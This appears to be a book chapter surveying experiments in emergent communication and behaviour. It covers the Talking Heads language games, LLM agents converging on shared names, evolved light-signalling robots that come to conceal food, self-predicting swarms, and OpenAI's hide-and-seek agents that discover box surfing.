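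From game 3 onwards, both agents prefer "bomida", and each success strengthens that preference. But before game 2, agent B's two words were tied, so it chose between them at random. If it had sent "lu", agent A would have understood, both would have settled on "lu", and A would never have heard "bomida". The agents end up with a shared word either way, but B's random choice determines which one.

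### Why one word wins

The same rule works in larger groups, even when everybody already understands both words. Suppose that 12 of 20 agents prefer "bomida" and 8 prefer "lu". About 60 percent of the games about low objects will then use "bomida" and 40 percent "lu". With steps of 0.1, an average game raises each player's score for "bomida" by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 and lowers its score for "lu" by the same amount. Some of the eight soon switch, so more games use "bomida" and the average change per game grows. If the group starts evenly split, the average change is zero at first, but a few chance games will upset the balance. As with the colours in the urn with squared odds, one word takes over every time, but which one varies between runs.

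The agents come to agree on words because each agent's score for a word reflects how well that word has worked with other agents. No part of the program compares their vocabularies or rewards the group for agreeing. According to Steels and colleagues, simulations showed that statistical learning alone, without a test of whether words work, does not lead agents to a coherent vocabulary.

A dominant word can also be replaced later. In a simulation with 20 agents, "xu" was at first the dominant word for one meaning, but "fepi" replaced it within 20,000 games.

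### The first run

The first public run began in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris in June 1999, as part of an art exhibition. On 28 June, Steels e-mailed his colleagues that the error rate in Paris was distressing. He blamed badly calibrated cameras, patches of reflected light that the agents treated as objects, and scenes so complicated that even people could not have played the game. The next day the team found that the feedback mechanism, including the hearer's routine for finding the object the speaker pointed at, had not been working at all. That evening, after repairs, the Paris agents were quickly building a successful vocabulary.

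The episode suggests that feedback is essential, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback, because within two days the team had also improved the lighting, simplified the scenes and fixed an error in how the agents scaled their measurements.

The run lasted about four months. Steels reports these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Games played | 400,000 |
| Agents by the end | just under 2,000 |
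| Success rate in the first 200,000 games | generally 70 to 80% |
| Words created | 8,000 |
| Concepts created | 500 |
| Core vocabulary | about 100 words |
| Share of use taken by the eight commonest words | about 80% |

Each game involved two agents, so an agent played about 400 games on average. A hearer that pointed at random would succeed at most half the time, because every scene contained at least two objects. The actual success rate was clearly higher, although it sometimes dropped sharply, for instance when the light at one site was poor.

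Four of the eight most common words were for positions: "gorewa" (top), "down" (bottom), "wogglesplat" (left) and "sesubipu" (right). The other four were for colours or brightness: "rouge" (red), "kazozo" (green), "wegirira" (blue) and "empty" (light).

Nobody could have guessed a word like "sesubipu" beforehand, since agents with, say, 15 consonants and 5 vowels could make more than 420,000 different three-syllable words. The kinds of meaning were easier to predict. Steels and colleagues explain that the words that spread best were for categories that work from different viewpoints and in different light, so words for fine distinctions of brightness spread less easily. The shared vocabulary was not specified in advance, but by his own account Steels anticipated it, writing that the mechanisms "all worked out the way it was expected".

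### Words from visitors

Some of the words came from people. Anybody could create an agent on the project's website, teach it words and send it to play. "Down" and "rouge" are obviously human words, and "empty" looks like one too. "Wogglesplat" probably came from a person as well, because the agents built their own words from simple syllables.

On 30 June, Steels noticed that the agents were using "green" to mean red, so he began teaching his own agents "rouge" instead. He wasn't sure that anyone could influence an established vocabulary. "Rouge" did become the common word for red, but other users may have taught it too.

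Not every word that users taught the agents caught on. Users also tried "gauche" and "links", the French and the German or Dutch for "left", but the agents came to use "wogglesplat" instead. The French "droite" (right) did catch on. Some agents initially used it for objects near the top of the view, presumably because they had learned it from scenes where an object was both high and on the right, but most eventually used it for objects in the rightmost quarter.

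A second run, from January to August 2000, added cameras in London, Cambridge, Tokyo and elsewhere. In London, underground trains passing beneath the gallery shook the cameras out of alignment, so the agents pointed at the wrong objects and their vocabularies sometimes became chaotic. Too many new agents also joined at the beginning. Steels and colleagues report that a shared vocabulary still emerged eventually.

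They had simulated this problem with a group of 20 agents. When they replaced one agent every 100 games, success fell somewhat but the vocabulary survived, whereas it collapsed when they replaced one every 10 games. At the slower rate an agent plays about 200 games before it leaves, and at the faster rate only about 20, which is too few to learn the existing words and pass them on.

Users caused the biggest surprise of the second run. A group of them, mostly students at the University of Hull, kept their agents together in Paris so that the agents would form a "tribe" with its own language. One user wrote on the project's forum that the tribe had a usable language in less than two days. According to Steels, members of the group later taught their agents obscenities, which spread to agents that schoolchildren could watch in public galleries. The organisers paused the experiment to add safeguards,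 and some of the users then attacked the servers. The program spread obscenities like any other words, so the organisers could have foreseen the spread without running the experiment, but they evidently had not planned for it.

Both runs produced a shared vocabulary, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if either were repeated. They differed in their sites, number of agents and users, and two runs are too few to show how often the process would fail.

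### Whether the agents share meanings

Agents may agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. In *Comment les robots construisent leur monde* ("How robots build their world"), Kaplan and Steels explain that two robots that only practise telling objects apart, and never communicate, usually build different systems of categories. One may divide positions very finely and the other colours, since either is enough to distinguish the shapes on a whiteboard.

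Communication makes the agents' categories more alike. When two categories fit a scene equally well, an agent chooses the one whose word has the higher score, based on the word's past success. The vocabulary therefore influences which categories the agents use.

Two robots can communicate successfully with a word that means something different to each of them, if the scenes they see don't separate the two meanings. For example, if the only red object on the board is a triangle and the only triangle is red, one robot can use "bopako" for the colour and the other for the shape, and both will pick out the same object. New objects can reveal the difference, which is one reason the team moved agents between sites with different boards.

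The best-documented case is the word "bozopite". Some agents used it for objects with a large area, others for wide objects. Most large objects were also wide, so the agents rarely misunderstood each other. Steels reports that "large area" became the dominant meaning once new scenes contained objects that fit only one of the two meanings. But Kaplan and Steels give "bozopite" as an example of an ambiguity that remained at the end of the experiment, and compare it to "large", which means "big" in English but "wide" in French. Both accounts can be true, because a meaning can be dominant without every agent using it.

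Kaplan and Steels also describe a kind of cultural selection. New agents kept joining, and they learned simple, general and effective categories more easily than awkward ones, so the shared system became simpler over time. Their article is a short summary and doesn't report how similar the agents' categories became or how much this varied between runs. It supports the claim that communication brings categories closer together, but it doesn't give enough information to predict how close they will get.

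### Robots with wheels and bodies

The Talking Heads could look but not do much else. Other researchers tried language games with robots that moved around.

In *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary*, his 2000 doctoral thesis published as a book, Vogt (2015) used wheeled robots made of LEGO parts and a homemade circuit board. He writes that he was the first to run Steels's language games on robots. He calls the resulting vocabularies "very limited" because the robots sensed and moved poorly and needed many repairs.

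Vogt also compared games that gave the hearer different kinds of help. In the guessing game, the hearer found out afterwards whether it had picked the right object. In the observational game, both robots attended to the same object from the start. In a third game, the hearer got neither kind of help and had to infer a word's meaning from the situations in which the word was used. The third game did not work properly in the thesis, although Vogt and a colleague later got it to work in a simulation. He has since concluded that this way of learning is much less powerful with real robots, with many agents, or when some words are far more common than others, and that learners in those conditions need shared attention or correction.

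In Steels's posture game, humanoid robots called Myons use words that stand for actions. The news article *Watch two robots invent their own spoken language* (Love, 2015) describes how each robot first moves in front of a mirror to learn how its motor commands change the way its body looks. Then one robot says a made-up word, and the other strikes the pose it associates with that word. If the pose is right, the speaker nods. Otherwise, the speaker shakes its head and demonstrates the correct pose.

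Steels told Love that "each time the experiment restarts another language will come out". The scoring rule would lead one to expect this, but Love's article has no count of restarts or of groups that failed to agree. Anyone can inspect the robots' word lists, so these are not secret languages of the kind that press reports have attributed to chatbots.

In 2011, Ruth Schulz and her colleagues in Australia described the Lingodroids, a pair of mobile robots that made up words for places. Each robot explored on its own and built its own map. When the two met, they played games in which they named their location, and further games gave them words for distances and directions. The designers had planned each type of game, but by combining these words the robots could talk about places their sensors had never recorded, such as one behind a closed door. When the researchers opened the door, the robots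 could use what they had learned to go there.

### How much the designers supplied

A sceptic could object that the designers of all these experiments had already built in most of what the agents appeared to achieve. In the Talking Heads experiment, they wrote the order of the steps, assigned the roles and programmed the agents to point at objects and correct each other. They gave all agents the same sensory channels and the same way of dividing them. Words travelled from speaker to hearer without errors, and the agents couldn't refuse to cooperate or change the subject. On this view, the agents added only the words to a procedure the designers had written.

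Steels and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they programmed the cooperation script into each agent and that, as far as they knew, how robots might develop one themselves was an open problem.

Their simulations also show how much the vocabulary depends on pointing. They ran 20 agents with ten meanings for 20,000 games and varied the randomness in the pointing during the run. No vocabulary formed while the randomness was high, but one formed after they removed it. When they restored the randomness to the same high level, the agents kept communicating successfully. The result was similar when they garbled the words instead. So the designers' feedback was necessary to get a vocabulary started, but much less so to keep it going. The failure of Vogt's third game with his robots is consistent with this.

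Steels and colleagues reply that they did not give the agents any words, categories or links between the two. No agent could see another's categories, and none had an overview of the group's vocabulary. The agents succeeded even though their vocabularies were never exactly the same. The script requires the speaker to send a word, but it does not specify that the word for "right" should be "sesubipu", or that the group should have only one common word for it.

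The reply is strongest for the conventions. Nothing in the code favours "sesubipu" over any other string, so apart from the words that people taught, the agreement came from the history of the games. The reply is weaker for the meanings, because the designers supplied the channels. If an agent has ten channels and halves each one up to five times, it gets 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible categories per channel, or 620 in total. Somebody could have listed them all before the experiment began. The agents could also combine categories, which makes the list much longer but doesn't add any other kind of meaning, so they could never have come up with a word for "yesterday" or "mine".

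Steels told Love that his humanoids start "from absolute zero", with no words and no concepts. This fairly describes their memory, but the rules of the game already have one robot name something and another respond. The experiments show that robots given these rules can agree on a vocabulary that nobody chose for them, but not that robots would begin to communicate on their own. Researchers leave more of the exchange open in the experiments described next, where signals arise through selection.

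### Language models that agree on a name

Large language models have recently taken the place of robots in these games. They have no cameras, so they play a simpler version, the naming game, in which two players each produce a name and succeed if the names match. The experiments are easy to repeat many times.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all now old models. In each game, two randomly selected agents each chose one of the same ten letters, which the program listed in a different order for each agent. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions included a record of its last five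 games but not the fact that it belonged to a group.

Groups reached a consensus with each of the four models. At first several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly became dominant. Groups running on every model except the oldest had a shared name by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached a consensus, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

This result only partly answers the sceptic's objection. The researchers supplied even more than the Talking Heads designers did, since they provided the list of names and the agents did not have to invent or interpret anything. But they did not write a rule for updating scores, and the models developed something similar themselves. In a test of one Llama model with only two letters, agents repeated their choice 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. Consensus can therefore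 emerge without a hand-written scoring rule, although the points still gave the agents a reason to match.

The repetitions also provide the kind of evidence that the Talking Heads experiment lacked. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the ten-letter game 40 times with each of two Llama models, 27 times with Claude and 20 times with the oldest Llama. If all letters had equal chances, each would win about four times in 40 runs, but some won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups systematically settled on "A" because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it from the start. An observer can therefore predict that there will be a consensus and, after enough replicates, which letters are likely to win, but can be nearly certain of the winner only in special cases.

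A group of agents may have a favourite even if its members seem to have none when tested alone and without a history. When the choice was between Q and M, agents of one Llama model with no memory of earlier games chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. But they favoured M after failed games. Agents that played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, returned to M 85 percent of the time. Agents with the opposite history returned to Q only 45 percent of the time. Across all the likely histories, agents chose M about 56 percent of the time by their third game. M then turned up in more successful games, which made it still more popular.

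Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established name, much as the Hull students had tried to change the language of the Talking Heads. They first gave every agent a memory full of successful games with one of the two letters, then added agents that always played the other. The number needed to switch the group depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. In one case 2 percent of the group was enough, and in another it took 67 percent. One model abandoned Q for M without any such agents, so its consensus on Q wasn't stable.

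*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the two-word game by varying which agents can meet. Its simulations use tables that Flint and colleagues extracted from four language models, rather than querying a model at every turn. The tables list how likely an agent is to choose each word given what it remembers. They are practical when there are few words and short memories. With two words and five remembered games, a full memory can take only 4⁵ = 1,024 forms, because each game has four possible combinations of words.

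Researchers can therefore find out how a group of language models is likely to behave without running the models again, though they still have to simulate the games. In this case they simulated up to 100,000 rounds, each with as many games as there were agents, and classed groups that hadn't agreed by then as non-converged.

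## Evolved robots that signal to each other

Researchers in evolutionary robotics can study how signalling arises without scripting it, as a language game does. They give simulated robots a lamp and a camera, score them for finding food, and breed new controllers from those of the highest-scoring robots. The program doesn't require a robot to use its lamp, so the researchers have to wait hundreds of generations to see whether the robots signal and what the light means.

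### How a robot controller evolves

Turing suggested in the 1950s that people could breed intelligent machines through mutation and selection instead of designing them. Researchers first evolved the behaviour of autonomous robots in the early 1990s, as Floreano and Keller (2010) recount in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*.

The controller is typically a small neural network. Each input unit carries a sensor reading, each output unit sets a motor, and a connection of a certain strength runs from every input to every output. If the shoebox robot's bumper had a strongly negative connection to the left wheel, hitting a wall would throw that wheel into reverse and swing the robot to the left. The genome is a string of bits that sets these strengths, often with eight bits, called a gene, for each connection. Evolution then goes through these steps:

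1. The program fills a population of genomes with random bits.
2. It builds a controller from each genome, tests it, and gives it a score, called its fitness.
3. It selects genomes with high scores.
4. It pairs the selected genomes and sometimes swaps stretches of bits between them, which is called recombination or crossover.
5. It flips each bit with a small probability, such as 1 in 100. These flips are the mutations.
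6. It replaces the old population with the new genomes and returns to step 2, usually for hundreds of generations.

In a genome of 240 bits, an average of 2.4 bits would change each time. The robots in these experiments don't learn during their tests. The population improves only because the program copies some genomes and discards others.

Replicate populations sometimes evolve the same behavior even when the score does not specify it. Floreano and Keller describe three populations of small round robots that evolved to drive around a looping maze without collisions. The robots had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other, and the score did not specify a direction. In all three populations, the best robots drove with the six sensors in front, because robots that drove the other way were more likely to hit corners. They also drove at about half their top speed. When the researchers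 forced them to go faster, they crashed more, since their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds. Someone who had thought hard about the robot's body might have predicted both results.

In another experiment, predator robots evolved alongside the prey they chased, in ten simulated replicates and three with physical robots. In both settings, the robots went through a series of pursuit and escape strategies, none of which lasted, so one generation's behavior would have been a poor guide to what later generations would do.

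The method suits questions about reproducibility because researchers can start each population from new random genomes and evolve it separately in identical surroundings. They can also go back to any generation, change one thing and test it again. This is practical mainly in simulation. In *Using Robots to Understand Social Behavior*, Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment with 100 groups of ten robots over 500 generations that took less than a week on 40 computers, but would have taken almost two years per experimental condition with physical robots.

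### Food, poison and a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues put ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source, both of which gave off red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

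Each robot also had a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light didn't directly affect a robot's score. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot whose light attracted others might get pushed away.

Floreano and colleagues varied how related the robots in a colony were and how the program selected robots. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The program selected either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, regardless of colony, or all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations each time, along with control populations whose blue lights didn't work.

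| Colony members | What the program selected | How the robots used the light | Scores compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food in 12 replicates, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Similar strategies, with less poison signalling | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Similar strategies, with less poison signalling | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food in all 20 replicates | Lower |

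To place each replicate on a scale, Floreano and colleagues calculated

signalling score = share of time at food with the light on − share of time at poison with the light on

A robot that had its light on for 80 percent of its time at the food and 10 percent of its time at the poison would score 0.7. The researchers also placed robots half a metre from a lit robot and recorded whether they moved closer. Among clones selected by colony, robots moved towards blue light in all 12 replicates that signalled food and away from it in seven of the eight that signalled poison.

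Both systems make sense, but signalling food worked better. Populations that signalled food had a mean score of 259.6, compared with 197.0 for those that signalled poison and avoided blue light. Floreano and colleagues think this is because robots could keep up the food signal while they ate. Zimmer (2007) reports in *Evolving Robotspeak* that similar colonies without working lights scored about 200, so signalling poison seems to have helped the robots little by the end.

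Biologists could have predicted that clones would help each other. Hamilton's rule states that helping at a cost to oneself can evolve if

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b the benefit to the recipient, and c the cost to the helper. If helping costs one point and gives the recipient five, it can evolve once r exceeds 0.2. In a separate experiment that Mitri and colleagues describe in their 2012 review, Waibel and co-workers controlled the costs and benefits for simulated robots and found that the rule exactly predicted the minimum relatedness for altruism to evolve.

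But the rule doesn't determine whether a colony will signal food or poison. The best available forecast comes from the 20 replicates, of which 12 signaled food and 8 signaled poison. With so few replicates, the true share of populations that would signal food could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

The unrelated robots selected as individuals did worse with working lights than without. They usually lit up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 replicates the others still tended to approach the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this behavior evolved in two stages. At first the robots flashed at random, and because they gathered at the food, more blue light came from there. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner. Once most robots did this, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

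### Robots that go dark near food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this process in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They tested groups of ten unrelated robots in the same kind of arena, selected the best individuals, and ran 20 replicates of 500 generations each.

In the first experiment, each robot's light came on at random half the time, and only the rest of its behaviour could evolve. From the third generation on, the area around the food was brighter than the rest of the arena because robots gathered there. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

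In the second experiment, the use of the light could evolve too. To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by brightness, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on. From these four shares p₁ to p₄ they calculated

I = (H_max − H) / H_max, with H = −Σ p · log p

H measures uncertainty about where the food is, and H_max is its value when all four shares are 25 percent. I is 0 if the light gives no information about the direction of the food, and 1 if the light always shows which quarter the food is in. For example, if the food lies in the brightest quarter 52 percent of the time and in each of the others 16 percent, I is 0.12.

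Average information reached 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply. After generation 52, the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. Mitri and colleagues had expected this, since robots that share food with unrelated competitors benefit from concealing it.

The robots' light never stopped revealing some information about the food, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light up to generation 500, which Mitri and colleagues call "somewhat surprising". Their explanation is that concealment weakens the selection that favors it. When the light reveals less, other robots respond to it less, so a robot that does light up at the food loses fewer points. The program then hardly selects against such robots, and mutations keep producing more of them.

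The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The pressure to go dark near food rose and fell with the robots' attraction to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 replicates. The researchers also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 onward. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but more of them were at the food, so the total information hardly changed.

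Individual robots differed widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never lit up near the food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light, although the average robot moved towards it. Knowing how the average robot behaves in all 20 populations is therefore not enough to predict what one robot will do.

Yong (2009) reported the experiment under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. In biology, a deceptive signal benefits the sender by misleading the receiver, whether or not the sender intends to. The robots' controllers have 33 connections running straight from inputs to outputs, with no part that could form a plan or keep track of what others expect.

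### Twenty populations with two colours

Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) then asked whether populations in identical surroundings would evolve the same signals. *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* describes 20 populations that evolved separately for 1,000 generations. Each consisted of 100 groups of 20 cloned robots. The arena had one food source and no poison, and a robot could detect the food only when on top of it. Each robot's score was the share of 1,200 time steps that it spent on the food.

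The robots could light up in blue or green, and their controllers had 36 connections. The program selected genomes by individual score, but the robots in each group were clones, so a robot that attracted others to the food helped copies of its own genome.

In all 20 populations, the robots evolved to show one of the two colours on the food, on average 86 percent of the time. Wischmann and colleagues call this the primary colour, whichever it was. In 11 populations, the robots hardly used the other colour. In the remaining nine, robots that were not on the food often showed it, so it indicated that there was no food where they were.

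The populations that ended up with one signal diverged early from those that ended up with two. In the one-signal populations, the primary colour on food was on average already more common by generation 10 than the secondary colour elsewhere, which had nearly disappeared by generation 50. In the two-signal populations, the secondary colour spread faster than the food signal at first and remained at least as common from then on.

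To find the cause, the researchers retested every generation of all 20 populations, blocking one use of one colour at a time. Blocking the food signal lowered scores in both groups. Blocking the second colour away from food never significantly changed the scores of the one-signal populations, but it lowered those of the two-signal populations in every generation after the first. The robots in those nine populations therefore benefited from the second colour almost from the start, so selection favoured keeping it.

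This is strong evidence about when the two groups diverged, but it doesn't quite show that the outcome was settled by generation 10. Wischmann and colleagues sorted the populations by their final behaviour and then compared the two groups' averages in earlier generations, so individual populations could have been closer to the boundary than their group's average was. As with the curious robots, restarting copies of each population from generation 10 would show how many still ended up in the same group.

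All populations had the same surroundings and scoring rule, so the difference must have come from their random genomes and from chance events in selection, mutation and recombination. Wischmann and colleagues call this historical contingency. The populations settled into two groups, unlike Pólya's urns, which spread evenly over a range.

The researchers then made every pair of populations compete by placing ten robots from each in the arena together.

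| | 11 one-signal populations | 9 two-signal populations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean performance alone | 0.196 | 0.168 |
| Mean performance in competition | 0.111 | 0.14 |
| Average fall | 43.6% | 16.1% |

On its own, an average one-signal robot spent about 235 of its 1,200 time steps on the food and a two-signal robot about 202, but the order reversed in competition. The robots had not been selected for coping with strangers during the earlier 1,000 generations, so the greater robustness of the two-signal populations was a side effect. Wischmann and colleagues treat the result as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, but their tests don't show how the second signal protects the robots.

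Two of the three researchers had worked on the 2007 study, in which populations had already split between food and poison signals, so another split is unlikely to have surprised them much. But no one could have predicted from the score alone which populations would win in competition. An engineer who tested each of the 20 populations alone and picked the best would probably have chosen one that did badly against the others.

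### Why the less efficient signals persist

Even if signalling food is better than signalling poison, it is difficult for poison-signalling populations to switch, because a signal works only together with the response to it.

If a mutation makes the robots in a poison-signalling colony light up at the food instead, they keep each other away from it, because they still avoid blue light. If a mutation makes them approach blue light instead, they gather at the poison, where they still light up. Either change alone lowers the colony's score, so the program will probably discard the genome before the other change can occur. Reversing the response to blue light is also likely to take several mutations, because eight connections link the four blue-light readings to the robot's two tracks. Biologists say such a population is on an adaptive peak, separated from a higher one by a valley of lower scores.

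The 2007 experiment supports this explanation. Among clones selected by colony, robots at the poison had their lights on 82.3 percent of the time, and no population switched strategy in the last 200 generations. In the two other conditions with poison signals, the robots used them only 18.3 and 24.0 percent of the time. Robots lose less by abandoning a signal they rarely use, and four of these populations switched from signaling poison to signaling food. A population may therefore be able to abandon a poor signal early on, before its members rely on it.

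Wischmann and colleagues offer the same explanation for their two-signal populations, and their blocking tests fit it. A two-signal population that merely stops using the second colour immediately loses points, even though populations that never adopted it do better. These results show that a switch was rare or absent over the generations the researchers ran, not that it would never happen.

A population's history can also help it adapt to a new task. In *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms* (2025), simulated robots evolved for 200 generations to retrieve red boxes, and then the task changed to green ones. Performance fell, but not to zero. The swarm returned to its old level in less than half the generations it had originally needed, and it recovered just as quickly when the red task returned. Here the old controllers needed only a partial change, which was already useful.

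### How far these results carry over

The two-colour experiment has 2²⁸⁸ possible genomes, but they can produce very few kinds of signalling. A robot can show blue or green, on the food or away from it. Anyone could have listed the main possibilities beforehand, including the two that evolved. The experiment shows that identical conditions can lead to different results even in a system this simple, but it cannot show how many different results a richer system would have.

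With a larger repertoire, some outcomes might not appear in any of 20 replicates. If a strategy evolves in 5 percent of populations, the chance that it never appears in 20 replicates is about 36 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 replicates.

Whether signals evolve at all also depends on the set-up. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, another simulation of agents and lights, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations each, even though the agents would have benefited from it. The review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* explains that a signal and the response to it are each useless or harmful without the other. Floreano's robots probably got past this problem because they crowded around the food, which made even random flashes worth responding to.

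Signalling can evolve even when researchers don't score robots for finding food. It did so in the simulated world of *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, which has no score for anything. Two robots reproduce when they are close together, and a random robot dies at each birth. The designers had, however, given each robot a channel to signal on.

Simulations can also leave out something that matters. In their 2012 review, Mitri and colleagues describe simulated cockroaches that formed larger groups than real ones because they could see through each other, so each detected too many neighbours. Physical robots, which block each other's view, matched the real insects better. Floreano and colleagues checked their simulator by putting evolved controllers into physical robots, where the controllers produced the same behaviour as in simulation. The finished behaviour therefore works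 outside the computer, but 20 populations of physical robots might not have split 12 to 8 as the simulated ones did.

### Swarms rewarded for predicting what they sense

All the signalling robots scored points for food, except those in the world without scores. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, use a score that has no connection to any task. Each robot has two neural networks. The actor chooses its next move, and the predictor forecasts its next sensor readings. A genome's fitness is

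F = average of (1 − |prediction − reading|)

over all time steps, robots and sensors. If a robot has 14 sensors that can each read 0 or 1, and it gets 12 of them right, its accuracy for that step is 12/14, or about 0.86.

These robots are rewarded for predicting correctly, whereas the curious AIBO was rewarded for getting better at predicting. One objection is that a robot could get a perfect score by sitting in a dark room where nothing changes. Kaiser and Hamann reply that in a swarm, the other robots are part of each robot's surroundings. A robot therefore depends on its neighbours, which all have the same controller as it does, to make its readings predictable.

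In Kaiser and Hamann's main simulation, 100 robots moved around a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each robot could detect whether each of 14 nearby cells was occupied, and it could step forward or make a quarter turn. The researchers varied the grid from 11 by 11 to 30 by 30 cells and ran evolution 50 times on each size. The best robots generally arranged themselves in stable patterns, such as clusters, lines, pairs or evenly spaced grids. In a line, for example, each robot blocks the one behind it, so the robots stay put and their sensor readings hardly change.

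The density of the swarm was a good predictor of the pattern the robots formed. On the smallest grids they had little room and formed groups, while on large grids they mostly formed pairs or lines, or spread out at random. The result was hardest to predict on grids of intermediate size. On the 16 by 16 grid, 50 runs produced seven of the nine patterns that Kaiser and Hamann distinguish. They defined the nine after looking at the results, so someone else might have counted more or fewer.

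The researchers could also narrow the outcome. A robot in a line has neighbours in front and behind, so the researchers fixed the predictions for those cells at "occupied" and let the others evolve. Then they fixed all 14 predictions to match a line.

| Grid | Lines, no predictions fixed | Lines, front and back fixed | Lines, all fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | 20% | 36% | 100% |
| 20 by 20 | 25% | 90% | 100% |

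The designers gradually turned an open-ended score into a task by fixing the predictions. Once they had fixed all of them, they could confidently predict the kind of pattern the robots would form, but not where each robot would stand.

Sensor errors also made the final pattern more uniform and therefore easier to predict. On the 20 by 20 grid without errors, 40 percent of runs ended in random dispersion, and the rest in pairs, lines or clusters. Random dispersion rose to 80 percent of runs when 5 percent of readings were wrong, and to 100 percent when 15 percent were wrong. A false reading can make a robot turn and break up a line, but it has little effect on robots that are already scattered.

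*Emergent Cooperative Thermoregulation in Lunar Swarm Robotics* (2026) simulates robots trying to survive the cold of the lunar night. The robots gathered and then circulated between the edge and the middle of the group. As a result, the exposure of the worst-off robot fell from about 0.71 to 0.26, close to the swarm's average of 0.23, although the reward did not include exposure. The paper gives a simple rule for circulating, in which every robot leans gently inward and any robot with less stored energy than all those it touches pushes towards the centre. Anyone who knew this rule could have predicted that the robots would take turns in the cold.

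## Strategies and skills that appear in large-scale training

When predator robots evolved alongside their prey, every improvement on one side gave the other side a new problem. Programs can produce the same effect without evolution by playing many millions of games and learning from them through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward).

In self-play, an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, so they improve as it does. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* describes an early example, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, whose moves rivalled those of the best human players after more than a million games.

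Suppose one shoebox robot earns reward for holding the ball and another for taking it away. Once the taker learns to knock the ball loose, the holder has to find a better defense, such as backing into a corner, where the knock no longer works. Each robot's task keeps changing even though the reward rule stays the same. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) introduces the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that learners create by adapting to each other.

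### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

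A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, and nobody earned anything then. After that, the hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but they earned no points directly for using boxes or ramps.

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
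|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

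These figures are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine and the others from Baker and colleagues. In a separate test of training scale, Baker and colleagues needed 132 million games to reach stage 4.

In the fifth strategy, which the researchers call box surfing, an agent stands on a box, grabs it and pushes, and both move. This works because a simulated agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the floor.

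### Which strategies the researchers expected

The first four stages didn't surprise the OpenAI team, according to Quanta Magazine. Baker and colleagues write that they had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and that the two strategies that followed surprised them. OpenAI wrote in a post that the team had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

These statements came after the experiment, so they are weaker evidence than a written forecast would have been. But they do specify which stages the team expected and which it didn't.

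The programmers did not anticipate box surfing, but if they had asked what would happen when an agent grabbed the box under its feet, they could have worked out the answer from the movement rule. Turing's mistake about the two voltages was similar. It would have been much harder to predict that training would find this trick, or that finding it would take another 270 million games.

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI firm Nnaisense, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such results should still surprise anyone after the strategies that programs had found in the video games Dota and StarCraft. He is partly right. By 2019 people could expect agents in a large self-play experiment to find some strategy nobody had thought of, but they couldn't have predicted box surfing specifically from those earlier results.

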